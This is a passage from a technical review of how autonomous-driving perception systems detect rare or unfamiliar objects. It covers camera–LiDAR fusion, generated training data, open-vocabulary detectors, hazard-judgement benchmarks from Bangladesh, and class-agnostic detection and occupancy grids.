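Late fusion cannot recover an object that the LiDAR detector missed, because the program discards camera boxes that don't match a LiDAR detection. It also did worse on objects less than 40% visible, with an average recall of 49.1, compared with 66.0 for CenterPoint alone.

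### Knowledge from outside the driving data

*FOMO-3D* uses camera images to propose objects that the LiDAR detector missed. It estimates each object's distance from the image, then corrects the estimate with LiDAR points. Its camera detector, OWLv2, was trained on more than 10 billion pairs of images and text. The system scored 27.6 on the six rarest classes. When Yang and colleagues replaced OWLv2 with a detector trained on nuImages, the score fell to 12.2, so much of the result comes from training on data from outside the driving datasets.

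AP on children rose to 29.8, but AP on pushable and pullable objects was 50.0, lower than with late fusion. The system is too slow to run in a moving car, but the team suggests using it to label recordings.

A camera-only detector can also learn from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. During training, *SemLT3D* (Vo, Vo and colleagues, 2026) cuts each labelled object out of the image and uses CLIP to measure how closely the object resembles each class name. It then trains the detector's own features to show the same pattern of similarities. A police officer, for example, may resemble "construction worker" more than "truck", so the detector learns something about related classes from even one example.

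The team also split part of the network into several smaller ones, called experts, and used the class names to send similar objects to the same expert. This helped only in combination with CLIP. Adding experts without guidance from the class names lowered the score on the rarest classes from 3.22 to 0.32, while training on CLIP's similarities alone raised it to 5.82 and the complete system raised it to 6.03.

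The table compares these detectors on the 18-class benchmark. StreamPETR is the camera-only detector on which SemLT3D builds.

| Detector | Sensors | All | Common | Medium | Rarest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | cameras, LiDAR | 44.4 | 79.9 | 53.0 | 4.8 |
| BEVFusion | cameras, LiDAR | 45.5 | 75.5 | 52.0 | 12.8 |
| Late fusion | cameras, LiDAR | 51.4 | 77.9 | 59.4 | 20.0 |
| FOMO-3D | cameras, LiDAR | 54.6 | 79.9 | 59.6 | 27.6 |
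| StreamPETR | cameras | 27.0 | 53.3 | 28.5 | 3.2 |
| SemLT3D, same image network | cameras | 29.6 | 50.9 | 34.6 | 6.0 |
| SemLT3D, larger image network | cameras | 41.1 | 62.1 | 40.6 | 20.8 |

With the same image network, SemLT3D nearly doubled StreamPETR's score on the rarest classes but scored 2.4 points lower on common ones. The version with a larger network scored 20.8 on the rarest classes, but without a StreamPETR result for that network, the method's contribution to the score is unknown. Vo and colleagues report a 10.17-point lead over BEVFusion, but this is relative to BEVFusion's LiDAR-only version. The lead over the version that uses both LiDAR and cameras is about 8 points.

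### Using nearby objects to correct a score

A LiDAR detector can also improve without a camera or new examples by using the other objects detected near an object. *NBA3D* (Lee, Lee and Choi, 2025) corrects the confidence scores of rare objects after an existing detector has finished. For each box with a rare label, it collects all other predicted boxes within four metres, or the five nearest if none are that close. A small neural network then estimates how likely the box is to be real and how far it is from a real object of a rare class. The new score is the average of the original score and two others based on these estimates.

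A "stroller" box with adults around it is more plausible than one surrounded by traffic cones. With the detector SphereFormer, AP rose from 3.8 to 20.2 on strollers and from 0.4 to 2.4 on personal mobility. The mean over four rare classes rose from 5.7 to 10.8. This mean also rose with the three other detectors in the study, though only from 6.4 to 7.6 with PillarNet. These means can't be compared with the figures in the table above, because the study counts children and police officers as pedestrians.

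The correction takes about one millisecond per frame, but it cannot find objects that the detector missed. It could also lower the score of a real object in an unusual setting. For example, it might treat a stroller that rolls into the road with no adult nearby as a false alarm, although detecting the stroller is most important in that situation.

### Pasting objects into recorded scenes

The simplest artificial training example is a copy of a real one. A program cuts out the laser points inside a labelled box, stores them, and pastes them into another scene where no other object is in the way. Since the program sets the object's position, nobody has to draw a new box.

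*VERIA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits of this approach. The copies are only as varied as the stored objects, so pasting 100 pushcarts 50 times each still gives only 100 different pushcarts. Programs also tend to place an object wherever there is empty space, whether or not it belongs there.

To avoid both limits, they generate new objects inside real camera images:

1. A vision-language model describes a particular kind of object, such as an excavator, and gives its typical size.
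2. An image generator paints the object into a chosen part of the scene, using the surrounding picture as context.
3. A second model checks whether the object is the right kind, fits the scene and has no visible faults.
4. A program estimates the object's depth and converts it into laser points with the spacing of a real scan.
5. The program discards the object if its size differs too much from the description.

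The team generated 550,098 candidate objects for nuScenes, and 71% to 77% passed both checks, depending on the models used. They report that the accepted objects improved detection of rare classes on nuScenes and Lyft, both for detectors that use only LiDAR and for those that also use cameras. Their examples of rare classes are construction vehicles, motorcycles and bicycles, which are much more common in nuScenes than strollers or e-scooters.

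The team's instructions for motorcycles and bicycles allow a seated rider and a box around both, which matches the nuScenes labels. But they do not call for passengers or loads, so the usual output would not include three people on a scooter. The team also instructs the model to look up the official dimensions of a real product, which would work poorly for a workshop-built vehicle such as a bhotbhoti, because it may have none.

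### Simulated objects and small sets of photographs

*SynthDrive* (2025) uses simulation to insert 3D models into driving scenes. The team added 40,026 generated A-frame signs and 19,544 generated warning tripods to their own driving data, equal to about 20% of the real training data. AP on rare categories rose by 3.5%. In a separate test on nuScenes, 20% extra generated data raised mAP by 2.1% and the motorcycle result by 4.0%.

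Generated images may improve a detector even when the generator learns from the same few photographs as the detector. Eker (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, tested this on 15 types of military vehicle. The team adapted the image generator FLUX.1 to each type with 8 or 24 real photographs and trained a detector on the same photographs. Adding generated images raised mAP at an IoU of 0.50 by up to 8.0% with 8 photographs per type. The generator had already learned from many other images, which probably let it show the vehicles in settings that the photographs lacked. The images are not street scenes, so the size of the gain may be different for driving.

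### Driving video generators and longer training

Some generators produce whole driving videos from a map, a text description and boxes that mark where the vehicles should be. The same boxes can serve as training labels.

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, found a flaw in how earlier studies measured the benefit of generated data. Those studies usually trained one detector on generated data and then on real data, and compared it with another trained only on real data for half as long. Some of the gain could therefore have come from the extra training.

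On nuScenes, doubling the training time on real data alone raised the detector's mAP from 34.5 to 38.4. With the same training time, detectors that also used videos from four earlier generators scored lower, between 35.4 and 38.1.

The team's own generator, Dream4Drive, starts with a real video and inserts a 3D model of an object. It keeps the depth and outlines of the background, so the edited video stays close to the original. Adding 420 such samples to 28,130 real ones raised mAP from 34.5 to 36.1 at the normal training time, but only from 38.4 to 38.7 at double the time. The 0.3-point gain could be due to chance, and overall mAP is a weak measure of performance on rare objects.

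### M4World and the trucks carrying trees

*M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested generated video on one rare object. Its generator produces matching camera videos and LiDAR scans. For each object, the user can specify a box, a class, a picture and a text description, such as the shape and colour of a truck.

The original generator could not reliably produce rare objects, even when given a description. The team had fewer than five real clips of many of these objects, so they adapted the generator to one object at a time. Half of the clips in this extra training contained the rare object, so that the generator would learn to connect the description with the object's appearance. The other half showed ordinary driving, to keep the generator from losing its ability to generate other traffic. The team also left the generator's original weights unchanged and trained only a small set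 of additional ones for a few hundred steps.

Their example is a truck carrying large trees, whose branches hide almost the whole vehicle when seen from behind. This is within-class rarity, since the object is still a truck. The team found fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings, so they generated 500 10-second clips and added them to 50,000 real clips to train a detector.

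| Training data | Recall on tree-carrying trucks | mAP on ordinary test data |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7 |
| 50,000 real and 500 generated clips | 69.7% | 66.8 |

The improvement is large, and the detector lost no accuracy on ordinary traffic. But the test contains only 99 labelled boxes, and the detector went from finding one of them to finding 69. With so few recordings of these trucks, the boxes probably show only a handful of different trucks. Some of the boxes may come from the clips the team used to adapt the generator. In that case, the detector may have learned to recognise those particular trucks, and its recall on others could be much lower.

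The test also lacks a comparison with simply repeating the few real clips more often, which would take much less work. Without that comparison, the result shows that the extra training data helped, but not that generating new video was necessary. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so it could have risen partly because the detector became more ready to report these trucks, including where there were none. The stable mAP on ordinary traffic makes a large increase in false alarms less likely.

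### Realistic pictures and better detectors

Studies of image generators often measure how realistic the images look instead of whether training on them improves a detector. A common measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated images with those of real ones. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike.

*R3D2* (2025), which inserts 3D objects into reconstructed driving scenes, reports that objects from other scenes and datasets had a similar FID to objects from the same scene. M4World had an FID of 34.8, compared with 41.7 for an earlier generator, MagicDriveV2. Cheng and colleagues also used a vision-language model to check whether each generated object matched its text description. The match rate was 59.1%, compared with 11.6% for MagicDriveV2, which had not received the descriptions.

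Measures of picture quality can reveal faults in a generator, but they do not show that a detector will find more real objects. A picture of an auto-rickshaw with four wheels could look realistic and still teach the detector the wrong shape. The table separates the detection results from these measures.

| Study | Generated objects | What the team measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4World | trucks carrying trees | recall on 99 labelled boxes | 1.0% to 69.7% |
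| SynthDrive | A-frame signs, warning tripods | AP on rare categories | up 3.5% |
| Eker | military vehicles | mAP at IoU 0.50, 8 photographs per type | up to 8.0% higher |
| Zeng and colleagues | objects inserted into nuScenes | overall mAP at equal training time | 38.4 to 38.7 |
| R3D2 | objects inserted into driving scenes | picture quality (FID) | similar to objects from the same scene |

None of these detection results covers auto-rickshaws, pushcarts, wheelchair users or heavily loaded scooters. M4World's method could plausibly work for them, but a team would still need a few real examples to adapt the generator and others, from different recordings, to test the detector.

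## Detectors that take the category as words or example pictures

An open-vocabulary detector can look for auto-rickshaws without labelled boxes of them. The user types "auto-rickshaw" or supplies a picture of one, and the detector returns the matching parts of the image being searched. Typing in a new category takes a few seconds and requires no further labelling or training.

### How words become boxes

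In its simplest form, the detector applies the text search described earlier to separate regions of an image:

1. A text network turns each phrase into a vector.
2. An image network finds regions that may contain an object and turns each one into a vector of the same length.
3. The detector compares every region with every phrase, usually by cosine similarity, and labels each region with the closest phrase.
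4. It discards regions whose best similarity is below a threshold.

The two kinds of vector are comparable because the networks learn from images with captions or labels. Training raises the similarity between matching images and phrases and lowers it between mismatched ones.

Suppose an image region showing an auto-rickshaw has a similarity of 0.31 with "auto-rickshaw", 0.24 with "car" and 0.22 with "motorcycle", and the threshold is 0.25. The detector labels the region "auto-rickshaw". If the user had entered only "car" and "motorcycle", the detector would output nothing for that region.

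Many newer detectors bring in the phrase earlier, so that it also affects where they place boxes. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe a model from Meta that outlines every object matching a phrase. It splits the decision in two:

p(candidate is an auto-rickshaw) = p(image contains one) × p(candidate matches, if the image contains one)

Multiplying probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 gives 0.72. On a street with only delivery vans, one van might still be the best match at 0.8, but if the first probability is 0.1, the product is only 0.08.

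### Why longer lists cause more mistakes

A user could enter hundreds of vehicle names to cover the world's roads, but each extra name is another possible wrong answer. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five detectors on aerial photographs. Cutting the list of category names from 80 to an average of 3.2 improved results 15-fold, but adding synonyms hardly helped.

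Aerial photographs look very different from street scenes, so the effect may be smaller for a car. But *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with more ordinary images. Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, had a published score of 43.1 on a collection of 13 datasets when each prompt named only the objects in that image. It scored 30.9 when the prompts named every category. Nobody can tell a car's detector in advance which objects will be in front of it, so the lower score is more relevant.

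### Why "motorcycle with three riders" is harder

An auto-rickshaw has a distinctive shape, which a single vector can represent fairly well. "Motorcycle with three riders" also specifies a number and a relation between objects. Its vector is likely to be close to that of "motorcycle with two riders", because the phrases share most of their words and few captions on the web count riders. The images may differ only by part of a third head. If a region showing three riders has a similarity of 0.33 with the first phrase and 0.34 with the second, the detector gives the wrong count. "A person in a wheelchair" and "a person pushing a wheelchair" are also hard to separate, because both phrases describe a person and a wheelchair.

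SAM 3 accepts only simple noun phrases, such as "yellow school bus", so *SAM3-I* (2025) extends it to longer instructions. Carion and colleagues instead paired SAM 3 with a general multimodal model, which breaks a request into simple phrases, checks the resulting outlines and, if they don't fit, tries other phrases. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the pair had an AP of 53.8 on short descriptions and 37.7 on long ones. The repeated attempts take time, which matters less when processing recordings than in a moving car.

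SAM 3 counts separate objects well, giving the right number for 93.8% of the images in CountBench, a counting test. On a busy street, however, a program would still have to match the detected people to motorcycles.

DashCop's triple-riding classifier avoids this matching step. Rawat and colleagues trained only two small layers, which they added to a network whose other weights stayed fixed. A small classifier like this needs labelled examples, but it is probably a better choice than a long phrase when a particular count matters often.

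### What pictures from the web add

The best argument for these detectors is their training data. SAM 3's main image set has 5.2 million images and 4 million different phrases, while nuScenes has 23 classes. Carion and colleagues also searched for unusual concepts using a list of 22.4 million entries based on Wikidata. People post photographs of auto-rickshaws online regardless of where robotaxi companies record, so web data can include vehicles that the driving datasets lack.

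Few-shot detectors learn new classes from a handful of labelled examples per class. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Scalable Open-World 3D Perception*, Peri (2026) reports that Grounding DINO scored 48 AP on COCO without training on it, while the best few-shot detectors scored 33. That part of the thesis is based on *Revisiting Few-Shot Object Detection with Vision-Language Models*, which reports that the few-shot detectors had many examples of 60 classes and only 30 examples of each of the other 20. On those 20 classes, Grounding DINO scored 54.3 and the best few-shot detector 14.2.

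However, the 20 "new" classes include cars and people, which are plentiful in Grounding DINO's training data. The few-shot detectors were not allowed to use such data. The result is good evidence that more training data helps, but weak evidence that a detector can find a vehicle from a word alone when that vehicle is also rare on the web.

Later detectors have improved on this. SAM 3 scored 53.6 zero-shot on LVIS, a photograph collection with more than 1,000 categories, compared with 20.5 for a small version of Grounding DINO. *VL-DINO* (2026) reports 41.8 on LVIS's rare categories. These scores are averages over everyday objects, so they do not show how well either model finds auto-rickshaws or pushcarts, and results probably vary a lot between vehicles. In *SearchAD*, for example, text searches found three-wheelers much more easily than wheelchairs. A team would have to test a current model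 on its own streets before relying on it or ruling it out.

### When "truck" means two different things

A detector can recognise an object and still be wrong under the dataset's labelling rules. Peri's example is "truck", which may mean a pickup on the web but an articulated lorry in driving data. nuImages also labels the cab of such a lorry as a truck and the trailer separately, but a detector trained on web data tends to draw one box around both.

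Suppose the lorry is 16 metres long, the cab takes up 4 metres of that, and both are equally high. Seen from the side, the IoU between the detector's box and the annotators' truck box is

IoU = 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25

The detector found the lorry and used the right word, but the benchmark counts a miss and a false positive. Bicycles cause the same problem, because nuImages includes the rider in the box and the web-trained detector often does not.

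Local class lists add names that are even less clear. Sharma and colleagues based the classes in BMD-45 on vehicle regulations and how manufacturers divide the market. The list separates "light commercial vehicle" from "truck", and "multi-utility vehicle" from "sport utility vehicle". Few web captions are likely to use these terms consistently, which may be one reason Grounding DINO scored only 13 in Bengaluru. The name "CNG" could also mislead a detector, because outside Bangladesh it usually means a fuel.

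### Aligning a detector with a few labelled pictures

A team can correct these differences by giving the detector a few labelled examples along with the class name, much as it would instruct a human annotator. There are three common ways to use them:

- **As a prompt:** a network turns the pictures into vectors and combines them with the vector for the name. The detector's weights stay the same.
- **To adjust the phrase:** training moves the vector for "stroller" until it matches the labelled strollers better, and changes nothing else.
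- **To fine-tune the detector:** training changes some or all of its weights.

*Revisiting Few-Shot Object Detection with Vision-Language Models* compares these methods on the 18 classes of nuImages, with ten labelled examples per class. The first four rows below use the same detector, MQ-GLIP.

| What the detector received | mAP, all classes | mAP, rarest classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class names | 17.0 | 8.4 |
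| Example pictures | 14.1 | 3.3 |
| Names and pictures | 21.4 | 10.3 |
| Names, pictures and descriptions written by GPT-4o | 22.0 | 9.4 |
| Adjusted phrase vectors (GLIP) | 19.4 | 10.4 |
| Best entry in a 2024 competition | 45.4 | 20.2 |

Pictures alone did worse than names alone, but using both did better than using either one. The written descriptions helped most where a name was vague. The AP for pushable and pullable objects, the class that would include pushcarts, rose from 3.6 to 15.3, while the result for debris did not change.

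Fine-tuning on so few examples brings back the problem of missing labels, because an image chosen for its stroller may also show unlabelled cars. The researchers therefore used the detector's own predictions to decide which classes were absent from an image, and penalised it only for detecting those classes. This raised the mAP of the detector Detic from 16.1 to 17.2.

The choice of pictures also affects accuracy. The AP for strollers was 13.1 with five random examples and 18.5 with the best of three sets. The strollers in the best set were larger, sharper and less hidden, so a team with 50 pictures of pushcarts should probably start with the clearest ones.

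The team that won the competition achieved much larger gains but did not publish its method. The runner-up, which scored 32.6, had ChatGPT write descriptive phrases, kept those that best matched the labelled examples, and used them to label the remaining objects before fine-tuning Grounding DINO. Even the winner's score on the rarest classes was less than a third of its 64.3 on the most common ones.

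nuImages is a good test of the definition problem but not of vehicles from other regions. Robicheaux and colleagues chose 100 datasets with objects or names that are uncommon on the web, from fields such as medicine, industry and sport. Grounding DINO scored 15.7 from names alone and 33.3 after fine-tuning on ten examples per class. In Carion and colleagues' tests on the same datasets, SAM 3 rose from 15.2 to 36.5.

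MQ-GLIP scored 12.0 there with or without pictures used only as prompts. Longer written instructions raised one general model's score from 5.4 to 7.4 and lowered another's from 13.3 to 6.1. For objects that barely appear in a detector's training data, changing its weights seems to work better than writing a more elaborate prompt. A small closed-set detector trained on all the labels scored 54.9, so ten examples are useful but do not replace a full local dataset.

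### Judging hazards on roads in Bangladesh

A car may have to judge whether an auto-rickshaw is about to stop, as well as recognise it. *BD-HazardVLM* tests whether vision-language models can make such judgements from a single image. Its 500 images show streets in Bangladesh, and 445 of them contain a major hazard.

For each image, a model had to choose the main hazard from 12 categories, such as a CNG stopping unpredictably or a bus blocking the view. It also had to rate the severity, recommend actions, and classify the risk as immediate or latent. A latent risk, such as a pedestrian who might step out from behind a bus, has not yet developed. The researchers tested three small open models without training them on the task.

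| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | MiniCPM-V-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hazard category | 38.2% | 35.0% | 27.6% |
| Correct timing | 9.2% | 12.4% | 1.6% |
| Correct severity | 58.8% | 61.2% | 49.8% |
| High-severity cases recognised | 5.2% | 0% | 22.4% |

All three models were right about whether there was a hazard about 89% of the time, but always answering "yes" would score about the same. Answering "rickshaw or easybike" for every image would score 41.0% on hazard category, better than any of the models. Qwen2.5-VL came close to doing this, choosing that category for 426 images when it was the right answer for only 205. Always answering "latent" would score 80.8% on timing.

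The timing scores depend heavily on the annotators' judgement, because a single image does not show how fast anything is moving. One student labelled each image and others reviewed it, so there is no measure of how often independent annotators would agree. The missed high-severity cases are a more serious failure, although they also depend on these annotators' judgement.

The benchmark also tests for geographic bias. Annotators marked 57.0% of the images as likely to make a model assume Western road features, such as zebra crossings or marked lanes, that are not there. They marked 64.8% as likely to cause other unsupported claims. The models had to identify these risks, and they recognised at most 1.8% of the marked images.

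The models did not necessarily hallucinate zebra crossings in the other 98%. The prompt had warned them not to invent such features, so a model might have followed the warning and then reported no problem. Measuring actual bias would require checking the models' descriptions against the images. The researchers also caution against applying their results to larger or proprietary models, and the ones they tested are far smaller than the strongest models now available.

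### What models forget when they learn to drive

Fine-tuning a vision-language model on driving data could improve such judgements, but the model may recognise fewer unusual objects than before. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* measures this forgetting in models that describe traffic scenes and answer questions about them.

The researchers ranked about 200,000 scenes from existing datasets with the rarity formula given earlier, took about 2,500 of the rarest and kept 1,000 after checking them by hand. The formula counts mentions in the scenes' descriptions, so an auto-rickshaw would rank as rare if it seldom appears in those descriptions, however common it is in Delhi.

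Each model then described the notable objects in the 1,000 images. A separate language model gave 1 point for an object that the description clearly mentioned, 0.5 for a vague mention and 0 for none. The retention rate compares the average before and after fine-tuning:

retention = score after fine-tuning ÷ score before

InternVL3-8B scored 55.2. RecogDrive-8B, a driving model built from it, scored 41.3, or about 75% of the original model's score. Other driving models retained between about 30% and 70% of their original models' scores. Models trained on more varied driving data generally retained more, but the models also differed in their original models and training methods.

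The proposed remedy, the Drive Expert Adapter, leaves the original weights unchanged. It adds learned vectors to each question and uses small extra networks for different kinds of scene, such as crowded junctions or bad weather. The table shows its effect on Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

| Version | Score on rare objects | Retention | Score on driving questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.8 | – | 28.7 |
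| All weights fine-tuned | 23.6 | 64.3% | 35.4 |
| One small set of added weights (LoRA) | 23.8 | 64.6% | 22.3 |
| Drive Expert Adapter | 29.0 | 79.0% | 41.0 |

Full fine-tuning lowered the score on rare objects by 13.2 points, and the adapter avoided 5.4 points of that loss, or about 41%. The adapter also gave the best answers to driving questions. Like the adapter, LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, but it caused almost as much forgetting as full fine-tuning, so freezing those weights does not prevent forgetting by itself.

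Some of the measured forgetting may be a change in what the models mention rather than in what they can recognise. Driving data often contains short answers about the objects that matter for the next manoeuvre. A model trained on it might leave geese by the roadside out of its description but still recognise them if asked. The omission is a problem either way for a car that relies on the description, but the remedy would depend on the cause. Asking the model directly about each object would show which explanation is right.

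### Speed on a car's computer

A detector in a car has to process each image before the next one arrives. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) sets a target of 25 frames per second, which allows 40 milliseconds per frame. SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds per image, but that is on an H200, a data-centre processor. With six cameras, as in nuScenes, it would need 180 milliseconds to process the images one after another.

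SAM 3 also handles one phrase at a time. It can reuse the image features for the next phrase but has to repeat the later steps. In video, it waits 15 frames by default to remove false detections, which takes half a second at 30 frames per second. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about seven metres in that time.

Other detectors are designed to run faster. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) describes YOLO-World, which gives up some accuracy for speed and processes the phrases before detection. If the list of phrases stays the same, the car does not need to run the text network. *Light-Weight Cross-Modal Enhancement Method with Benchmark Construction for UAV-based Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (2025) reports running an open-vocabulary detector in real time on a drone with a Jetson Orin NX, a small onboard computer.

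The larger Jetson AGX Orin, which is also used in vehicles, ran PixOOD at 75 frames per second on small images and 35 on larger ones. PixOOD marks unfamiliar areas without using words, but like many open-vocabulary detectors, it relies on a large pretrained image network. Models that plan the whole drive are much slower. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) cut the time for one of them on the same computer from 1,710 to 870 milliseconds. Some of these models are therefore too slow for immediate reactions, but speed does not rule out word-prompted detection in general.

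### Labelling recordings offline

Speed matters much less when the model labels recordings in a data centre. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) describes OWLv2 as impractical to run on a vehicle with limited hardware but valuable for labelling driving data automatically. A team could use such a model to find auto-rickshaws, have people correct the boxes, and then train a small closed-set detector to run in the car.

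As with the Bengaluru labels, the main risk is a missed object. Carion and colleagues therefore built the training data for SAM 3 by checking whether each outline was good and whether the model had found every matching object. Language models trained to make these checks roughly doubled the speed of labelling, and people corrected the images that failed.

Example pictures are more useful during annotation than in a moving car. If SAM 3 misses a row of pushcarts, an annotator can draw a box around one, and the model searches the same image for others like it. Three such corrections raised its main accuracy score by 21.6 points compared with text prompts alone.

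The automatic check of outlines worked well on new kinds of images without further training, but the check for missing objects needed some human labels first. A team labelling streets in Dhaka should therefore expect to search some images completely by hand, especially for vehicles that the model often misses.

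## Whether a vehicle must name an object to avoid it

A car can avoid an auto-rickshaw without recognising it, as long as it detects that something is there. If the car tracks which space is occupied and stays out of it, gaps in its list of object classes should matter little for safety. This is a serious objection to worrying about those gaps. Engineers have two main ways to track occupied space without naming what fills it. Class-agnostic detection draws a box around every object without assigning a category, while an occupancy grid divides the space around the car into small volumes and marks each one as free or filled.

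### Grouping laser points into objects

Some class-agnostic detectors are neural networks that learn to separate objects from background. They still learn from labelled boxes, so they can learn to ignore pushcarts just as an ordinary detector can. A purely geometric method avoids this problem. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *CODA*, used one to search LiDAR scans for unusual objects:

1. The program finds the road surface and deletes the laser points on it.
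2. It arranges the remaining points in a range image, in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour.
3. It compares neighbouring pixels and groups those that seem to belong to the same object.
4. It draws a box around each group, except for groups that are very small or far away.

For step 3, the program calculates an angle from two neighbouring laser beams:

θ = arctan[d₂ sin α ÷ (d₁ − d₂ cos α)]

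Here d₁ is the longer distance, d₂ the shorter one, and α the angle between the beams. The calculation uses only these three values, so it is the same for a car and a bhotbhoti. A large θ means the two points probably lie on one surface, while a small θ means the distance jumps between them. Suppose the beams are 0.2 degrees apart and the threshold is 10 degrees. Points at 20 and 20.05 metres give a θ of 54 degrees, so they go in the same group. Points at 20 and 25 metres give 0.8 degrees, so they don't.

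The groups also include trees and buildings. To remove them, Li and colleagues used a segmentation model with names for nine kinds of background, including "fence" and "pole". Their method therefore needed names for everything except the objects they were looking for. They also removed familiar road users, because they wanted only unusual ones.

The team tested the method on 399 objects that KITTI's annotators had mostly labelled "misc". The table shows the percentage of objects found, by size in the image. The anomaly detectors look for things that differ from their training images.

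| Method | Medium, IoU 0.5 | Large, IoU 0.5 | Medium, IoU 0.3 | Large, IoU 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 6.7 | 8.3 | 26.4 | 28.8 |
| Better of two anomaly detectors | 9.0 | 21.8 | 12.3 | 39.5 |
| Laser grouping with filters | 23.8 | 44.9 | 39.6 | 63.9 |

Grouping laser points worked much better than the other methods, but it still missed more than a third of the large objects, even when a loosely fitting box counted as a detection. The filters may have caused some of these misses by discarding objects that the grouping had found.

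### How an occupancy grid works

An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into small cubes called voxels. With voxels 40 centimetres wide, a region 100 metres long, 100 metres wide and 6.4 metres high contains one million of them. With voxels 10 centimetres wide, it would contain 64 million, so smaller voxels quickly require much more memory and computation.

In the traditional version, each voxel has a probability of being filled. A laser pulse that ends in the voxel raises the probability, and a pulse that passes through lowers it. The program adds up the evidence as

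L = Σ ln[pᵢ ÷ (1 − pᵢ)]

where pᵢ is the probability that pulse i alone would suggest. L starts at 0, which means 50%. Suppose that a pulse ending in the voxel suggests 0.7 and a pulse passing through suggests 0.4. After three pulses have ended there, L is 2.54 and the probability is 93%.

Newer systems use a neural network to predict the grid from camera images, laser points or both. The network can fill in parts of an object that are hidden from the sensors, such as the far side of a van. Because it learns this from examples, its predictions may be worse for an unfamiliar vehicle.

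A grid is particularly useful for awkward shapes. The 1.6-metre-wide board carried by the scooter in the earlier example spans about four voxels, and the car can keep clear of it without identifying it. The grid alone does not show which voxels belong to the same object or where that object is going, so the car also has to compare successive grids to estimate motion.

### Small, low, distant and overhanging objects

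The gaps between laser beams widen with distance. If neighbouring beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically, the gap is 7 centimetres at 10 metres and 35 centimetres at 50 metres. A box 30 centimetres high would reflect about four rows of beams at 10 metres and at most one at 50 metres.

Low objects are hard to detect at any distance because their LiDAR points are so close to the road surface. Li and colleagues removed points at ground level partly to avoid reacting to tin cans and small branches, but the same step can remove a cable or a brick. The benchmark *OpenAD* (2024) starts its search with camera images because LiDAR alone cannot detect cables or nails near the road. An open manhole is even harder to detect with an occupancy grid, because the hazard is empty space.

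Thin objects can disappear from the grid as evidence accumulates. Suppose a chain hangs across a driveway and only one in four pulses entering a voxel hits the chain. With the values above, the estimated probability that the voxel is filled is 41% after four pulses and 2% after 40. Engineers can give more weight to hits, but then dust and stray reflections also stay marked as obstacles for longer.

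Overhanging objects pose a different problem, because a branch over the road looks the same as a wall when a grid is flattened into an overhead map. If the car ignores everything above a certain height, it can drive under the branch but may also fail to detect a ladder sticking out of a lorry. The car needs to keep the height information and compare it with its own height.

Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. Nobody was injured. Waymo attributed the collisions either to how the system detected the object or to how it responded, but didn't say how many had each cause. The collisions show that even a commercial fleet can have difficulty with simple, stationary obstacles, but they don't establish that its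 sensors failed to register them.

### CODA: 1,500 scenes with unusual objects

Li and colleagues built CODA to test detectors on objects outside the usual class lists. An object qualified if it blocked or was about to block a possible path of the car and was either an uncommon type or an unusual example of a common one. The team used the laser method to discard about 90% of the million scenes in ONCE, a Chinese dataset, and checked the rest by hand, which left 1,057 scenes. They used existing labels to help choose another 309 from KITTI and 134 from nuScenes.

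The 1,500 scenes contain 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes. The classes include wheelchairs, carts and strollers, but most of the objects are traffic equipment such as cones and barriers. Tricycles count as a common class because they are already labelled in SODA10M, the Chinese dataset the team used to define "common".

In the main comparison, the team ignored names, so a detector got credit for boxing a dog even if it labeled it a pedestrian. A RetinaNet trained on BDD100K did best, with an average recall of 12.8% on CODA over ten IoU thresholds. It scored 40.4% on BDD100K itself. Even at the loosest threshold, 0.5, no detector found more than 25.2% of CODA's objects.

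Removing the class labels from the output did not solve the problem, since networks that only proposed boxes reached at most 10.6%. All of these detectors date from 2022 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but they show why detecting every object is hard for a network trained on a short list of classes.

### OpenAD: 206 categories in 3D

*OpenAD* has 2,000 scenes from Argoverse 2, KITTI, nuScenes, ONCE and Waymo. A multimodal model selected scenes with unusual objects, and people checked the selections. Annotators then added 2D and 3D boxes for 6,597 objects that were unlabelled in the original datasets. With 13,164 common objects from the existing labels, the total is 19,761 objects in 206 categories. They include unusual forms of familiar things, such as a motorcycle under a rain cover.

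The table gives average recall for 3D detectors on the nuScenes scenes. "Familiar" means the category appears in the nuScenes training labels. OpenAD-Y uses the open-vocabulary detector YOLO-World to find objects in the image and then estimates a 3D box for each.

| Detector | Familiar categories | Unfamiliar categories |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion (closed-set) | 59.9% | 0% |
| Find n' Propagate (open-vocabulary) | 18.5% | 10.8% |
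| OpenAD-Y, with LiDAR | 30.0% | 12.7% |
| OpenAD-Y and BEVFusion combined | 62.7% | 12.1% |

BEVFusion could have detected some of the unfamiliar objects and still scored 0%, because a match requires both a box in the right place and a name whose similarity to the correct one is at least 0.9. If it boxed a pushcart perfectly but labeled it a trailer, the detection would probably not count. The same rule applies to the open-vocabulary detectors. YOLO-World could also search for "object that affects traffic" or "others", but neither label is likely to match a specific one such as "cement block".

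A score based on position alone would be more useful for judging whether a car could avoid these objects. *OpenAD* does not report one, and it leaves tests of occupancy prediction to future work. Its combined system shows that open-vocabulary and closed-set detectors complement each other. On their own, the open-vocabulary detectors often drew boxes around irrelevant things such as the sky, or around several parts of the same object, so a car could not practically brake for every box.

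### Problems with choosing the scenes in advance

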